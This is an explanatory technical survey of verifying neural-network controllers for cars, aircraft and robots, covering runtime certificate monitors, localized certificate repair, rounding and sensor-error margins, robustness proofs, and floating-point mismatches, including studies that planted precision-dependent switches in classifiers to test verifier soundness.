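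For certificates with ReLU units, the monitor first checks whether any forbidden state is within reach. If none is, the check is complete. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and a forbidden one for a point on the edge of the certified region. The certificate is linear around that point, so its conditions reduce to linear inequalities. The monitor checks them there, then in neighbouring linear regions, each of which differs from the last in whether exactly one unit is on or off.

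The test case was one satellite approaching another in orbit, with three position and three velocity variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier needed 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It found no answer within two hours for eight layers of 16 units. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every certificate tested, even with a 20-second lookahead. These averages support the claim that the method is practical, but the proof requires every check to finish on time.

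The conventional verifier had shown within six seconds that a certificate with 16 layers was invalid. With this certificate, the monitor raised a warning in only 5 of 323 runs when its lookahead was 4 seconds, and in 181 when it was 20 seconds. An invalid certificate can thus be good enough for part of the state space. But a longer lookahead also includes states that the satellite would never reach, so some warnings may be unnecessary. Once the monitor has issued a warning, its verdict stays negative for the rest of the run.

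Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may react too late if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region. The number of linear regions to check also increases near the edge, so the monitor may be slowest when the fallback has the least time to react.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

An assumption can fail permanently, for example when a rockfall blocks a route covered by a mining vehicle's safety certificate. A fallback controller can stop the vehicle each time it approaches the rockfall, but the assumption still fails there. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the certificate only in the area around the new obstacle.

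Their method draws a box around the obstacle with a margin on each side and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to adapt the certificate without changing the controller. If that fails, it adjusts both together, and as a last resort it retrains them for this box alone.

The old and new certificates must also be compatible where the system crosses from one area to the other. These certificates use the opposite sign convention, with positive values for forbidden states and values of zero or below for certified ones. At each step, the new value must be at most λ times the previous one, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1, so it can never become positive from a certified state. To extend this rule to the crossing, the method checks that the highest value just after entering the box is at most λ times the lowest value just before, and it does the same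 for leaving the box. If both checks succeed, the combined certificate is valid for unlimited time.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks, adding five new obstacles. It repaired the controller in every case, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where retraining succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. At ten decisions a second, even a ten-second repair lasts a hundred control periods, so the vehicle needs a way to stay safe while it waits.

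The repair removes the assumption that the obstacles never change but keeps the range assumption. Lv and colleagues model a bounded state space in which every command leads from one state to another within that space. For the cruise controller, this would mean assuming that the gap can never exceed 100 metres.

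## Rounding and sensor error in range-restricted proofs

The proofs described so far treat the network as a function on real numbers and assume that the controller receives the exact state. In practice, a controller stores each number in a limited number of bits, so most of its operations round their results, and its sensors are accurate only to within some tolerance.

Small errors matter most at the edge of the loop invariant. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 63.2 metres per second, full braking at 100 m/s² uses 19.97 metres and leaves a gap of three centimetres. If the hardware delivers only 99 m/s², the car needs 20.17 metres and crashes.

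### How value ranges determine the rounding error

Small embedded chips often use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. A signed Q-bit word has one sign bit, I integer bits and π fractional bits, so Q = 1 + I + π. It covers values from about −2^I to 2^I in steps of 2^−π. If the chip rounds by dropping the digits that do not fit, each rounding changes a value by at most one step.

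The engineer has to choose I large enough for the largest value, and the remaining bits set the precision. For a gap stored in 16 bits:

| Largest gap | Integer bits | Fractional bits | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7 | 8 | 0.004 m |
| 1,000 m | 10 | 5 | 0.03 m |
| 5,000 m | 13 | 2 | 0.25 m |
| 20,000 m | 15 | 0 | 1 m |

No word length covers all real numbers, so a fixed-point controller needs value ranges even if its network is safe for every real input.

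Intermediate results need ranges too. The small network that crashed in an earlier example computes 25p + 3.75c − 3175 before clipping. With gaps p from 0 to 100 and closing speeds c from −200 to 200, this sum lies between −3,925 and 75. It needs a sign bit and 12 integer bits, which leaves three fractional bits in a 16-bit word. The weight of 25 also magnifies a rounding error of 0.004 in the gap to about 0.1 in the sum. Clipping removes this error because the sum stays well below −100 in every state that the query covers.

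A value outside the format's interval can do more damage than rounding. Many chips keep only the lowest bits of a number that is too large, so the value wraps around. In a format that covers −128 to 128, a gap of 300 metres becomes 300 − 256 = 44 metres, which passes the range check. The range check therefore has to come before the conversion to the narrow format, unless the hardware stops at the largest value instead of wrapping.

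Floating-point numbers cover a far wider range because each number has its own scale, but their rounding error grows with the size of the number. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000008 apart near 100 and about 0.0005 apart near 5,000. An error analysis therefore still needs bounds on the values. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) takes such bounds for a cruise control system from the control model, the design specifications and simulations. With these bounds, FPTaylor, a tool that computes worst-case rounding errors, gave an error of at most 0.146 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0000174 for 32-bit numbers. If a value falls outside the assumed bounds in operation, these error limits no longer apply.

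### The margin for sensor error

Let p be the true gap, p̂ the sensor's reading, and δ the largest difference between them. The range formula R concerns the true gap, but the controller can check only the reading. Since p lies between p̂ − δ and p̂ + δ, the checked interval has to shrink by δ at each end:

```
lo + δ ≤ p̂ ≤ hi − δ    →    lo ≤ p ≤ hi
```

For gaps from 0 to 100 metres and an error of up to 0.25 metres, the controller should accept readings from 0.25 to 99.75. A smaller margin would not be enough, because a reading of 99.8 could come from a true gap of 100.05. With this margin, the check may reject in-range gaps below 0.5 metres or above 99.5. If the controller rounds the reading before checking it, the rounding error has to be added to δ. If the sensor's error is proportional to the gap, say up to 2%, the upper limit for the reading falls to 98 metres.

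The loop invariant needs a margin as well. A reading of 18.1 metres at a closing speed of 60 satisfies it, since 60²/200 is 18. With errors of 0.25 in both values, the true gap could be 17.85 metres and the true speed 60.25, which requires 18.15 metres. When the gap is closing, a controller that checks the invariant should therefore use the worst case:

```
2B(p̂ − δ)  >  (ĉ + δ)²
```

Sensor error also changes the network query. The network computes its command from the reading p̂, but the command's safety depends on the true gap p. If p can range from 0 to 100 metres, the verifier has to consider readings from −0.25 to 100.25. With the narrower check in the controller, only readings from 0.25 to 99.75 reach the network.

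### Errors as the moves of an opponent

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE to cover errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They describe each error as a short program. For an error of up to δ in the acceleration, the program is

```
ε := *;  ?(−δ ≤ ε ≤ δ);  a := a + ε
```

To model a sensor error, one program alters the measured value before the controller decides, and another restores the true value afterwards. The error then affects the decision but does not itself change the car's position.

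Differential game logic, an extension of dL, makes these programs part of a game between two players. Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the system safe. Angel, the opponent, chooses the errors and everything else the model leaves open, such as how long each motion lasts. A control envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe by choosing actions that the envelope permits. The ordinary safety proof does not establish robustness, because it shows only that permitted actions are safe when the system executes them exactly, and a slight change might turn a permitted action into a forbidden one.

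Proving statements about such games is undecidable in general, so the researchers derive a condition on a single pass that needs only real arithmetic:

```
for every state x in I and every possible reading x̂ of x
there is an action u that the envelope permits at x̂
such that for every error ε, the envelope permits u + ε at x
```

If this condition is true, the envelope is robust. When all errors are zero, the condition requires only that the envelope permit at least one action in every state. If the condition fails, the envelope may still be robust, because the failure may occur in a state that satisfies the invariant but that the system never reaches. For cruise control, every state that satisfies the invariant is a permitted starting state, so a failure means the envelope is not robust.

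In this condition, the action u may depend on the true state x as well as the reading x̂. A real controller knows only x̂, so a robust envelope does not guarantee that a suitable controller exists. The query for a particular network g removes this difficulty, because it computes the command from the reading alone:

```
Are there x, x̂ and ε with
    I(x) ∧ R(x)  ∧  x̂ is a possible reading of x  ∧  −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ
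    ∧  ¬M(x, g(x̂) + ε) ?
```

If no such values exist, the network is safe for unlimited time despite the errors, as long as its values pass the range check.

The verifier still works with the real-valued network and doesn't have to model individual bits. A separate tool, Daisy, produces a fixed-point version whose output never differs from g by more than δ. The opponent could have produced any command that this version outputs, so the proof covers it. Daisy bounds the rounding errors by interval or affine arithmetic, which again requires ranges for the inputs. If the brakes are also imprecise, their error and the rounding error together must stay within δ.

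### A robot between two walls

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert illustrate the method with a robot at distance p from a wall, with speed v towards it. The controller chooses v at least once every T seconds, and p must not become negative.

Their first envelope permits only speeds towards the wall, with v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p. It is safe in exact arithmetic but not robust, because the only permitted speed at the wall is zero and any positive error there causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because a robot commanded to stand still ten metres away can creep forward at 0.25 metres per second due to error. It then reaches the wall after 40 seconds with no way to back up.

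The second envelope lets the robot reverse. At the wall, the controller then needs a command v with v + δ ≤ 0 and v − δ ≥ −V, where V is the top speed. Such a command exists exactly when δ ≤ V/2. If a second wall stands at distance W from the first, the errors of one period must also fit between the walls, which requires δT ≤ W/2.

For a concrete case, they set T = 1, V = 10 and W = 100, and use a simple formula in place of a network:

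```
v  =  M − 100/(p̂ + 10)
```

With M = 10 and an exact reading, the speed is zero at the wall and less than p everywhere else, so the robot never hits the wall. But there is no room for error at the wall itself. The researchers therefore lower M to 9.5 and allow errors of up to 0.25 in both the reading and the speed. The formula's curve now touches the line p̂ − 0.5 at p̂ = 0 and lies below it elsewhere, so

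```
v + ε  ≤  (p̂ − 0.5) + 0.25  ≤  (p + 0.25) − 0.25  =  p
```

In one second, the robot cannot travel further than its distance from the wall. The reduction in M equals the sum of the two errors. At the far wall, the formula drives the robot back at more than 8 metres per second. The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that the robot stays between 0 and 100 metres, so in this example the range is part of what the proof guarantees.

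Daisy first produced a version with 32 bits for every number. Its worst rounding error was 0.00000537, about 47,000 times smaller than the proof requires, and a hardware design tool calculated that each decision would take 68 clock cycles. When the full error of 0.25 was allowed, no number needed more than 17 bits, and the calculated time fell to 30 cycles. The bits cannot be reduced much further because the software computes the fraction as 1/(0.01(p̂ + 10)), whose denominator is about 0.1 near the wall. Division then magnifies an error in the denominator about a hundredfold, so the denominator has to be accurate to within about 0.0025.

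### The published cruise control envelope

The cruise control envelope from the earlier VerSAILLE study failed the robustness test because, at the edge of the invariant, it permits only braking at exactly −B. An error that weakens the braking takes the car out of the invariant, and one that strengthens it takes the acceleration below −B, which the envelope does not permit.

The strict inequality in the invariant does not solve the problem, because no single positive error bound δ works in every state. At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 63.2, the car needs to brake at only about 99.86, so it can tolerate an error of 0.14, but it can tolerate less in states closer to the edge of the invariant. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) uses "robust" in a weaker sense, for properties that still hold under sufficiently small disturbances. An engineer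 choosing a number format needs one δ that applies in every state.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope so that it no longer relies on exact full braking, then proved the new version safe and robust in KeYmaera X. If the error is at most 1, such a revision could, for example, use a braking rate of 95 instead of 100. While the gap is closing, the invariant becomes 2 · 95 · p > c². The envelope always permits accelerations from −100 to −95, so any command between −99 and −96 stays within the permitted range despite the error. At a closing speed of 60, the car has to keep a distance of 18.95 metres instead of 18.

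Planning with 98 would be just enough for an error of 1, but the network would then have to output exactly −99 at the edge. Planning with 95 leaves extra distance, so a range of commands is acceptable.

### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used N³V to verify four networks, first assuming no errors and then allowing for them. One is a cruise control network from the earlier study. The second, trained for the new study, chooses between full braking, coasting and full acceleration. The other two are the aircraft networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend", which had passed the original query for intruders in level flight.

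| Network | Allowed error | Time without errors | Time with errors | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 656 |

All four networks passed. Checking the first took 4.6 times as long when errors were included, probably because the revised specification is more complicated. The increase was much smaller for the other three.

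The allowed error for the aircraft networks is uncertain because the conference paper doesn't give it as a decimal. The paper prints it as 25⁻³ in both the text and the table, which equals 0.000064 but could be a misprint for 25·10⁻³, or 0.025.

Three of the networks choose from a list of actions, so a tiny error can change which action they choose. If two actions have scores of 4.000 and 4.015, errors of 0.01 in opposite directions reverse their order. Rounding will change some decisions, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe wherever the two highest scores differ by no more than twice the allowed error.

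Hardware savings were much smaller than for the robot. The first network needed 31 or 32 bits per number despite an allowed error of 1, and its running time did not change. It has more than 12,000 weights and other parameters, and a worst-case analysis must assume that their rounding errors add up. The aircraft networks needed 42 bits at uniform precision. Mixing word lengths saved 6.18% of the bits for one and 5.2% for the other, again without making them faster. Daisy took 1.5 to 2 hours per network.

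The error model for cruise control with arbitrary accelerations covers only the controller's output, and the aircraft study uses a similar model. Only the robot example includes sensor error. A proof for a real car would also need to account for errors in the measured gap and speed.

### Verified networks in floating-point arithmetic

Many deployed networks use floating-point numbers, for which the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. Fixed-point addition avoids this problem, since numbers in the same format add exactly as long as the result fits.

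Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this difference to build hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's switch depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

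They tested eight verifiers, and all missed the switch for precision and the hardest of three switches for the order of additions. Several guard against rounding errors in their own calculations but still verify the real-valued network rather than the one that runs on the device. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are reliable for a deployed network if the tool follows the device's exact order of operations and rounding rules. A graphics processor may not use a fixed order. Continental (2026), a partner in the project, has announced a verifier that accounts for different orders.

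These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary ones fail. Murray (2026) examined both kinds of network in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He used a certifier that had proved, for real arithmetic, that small changes to an image would not alter a network's classification. For three normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. He found none at the sizes normally used in tests.

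He then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic, the two steps almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the rounding errors became large, and 24 of 9,549 certificates were false. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, too little to arouse suspicion. Bounds on the hidden values, which a fixed-point design requires anyway, would have revealed the inflated numbers.

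Verifying the program code would avoid the mismatch between the real-valued network and its implementation, but current tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% of them and wrong verdicts for 3%. One test used the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the deployed code, though the error is far smaller than the tolerance of 1 in the cruise control study.
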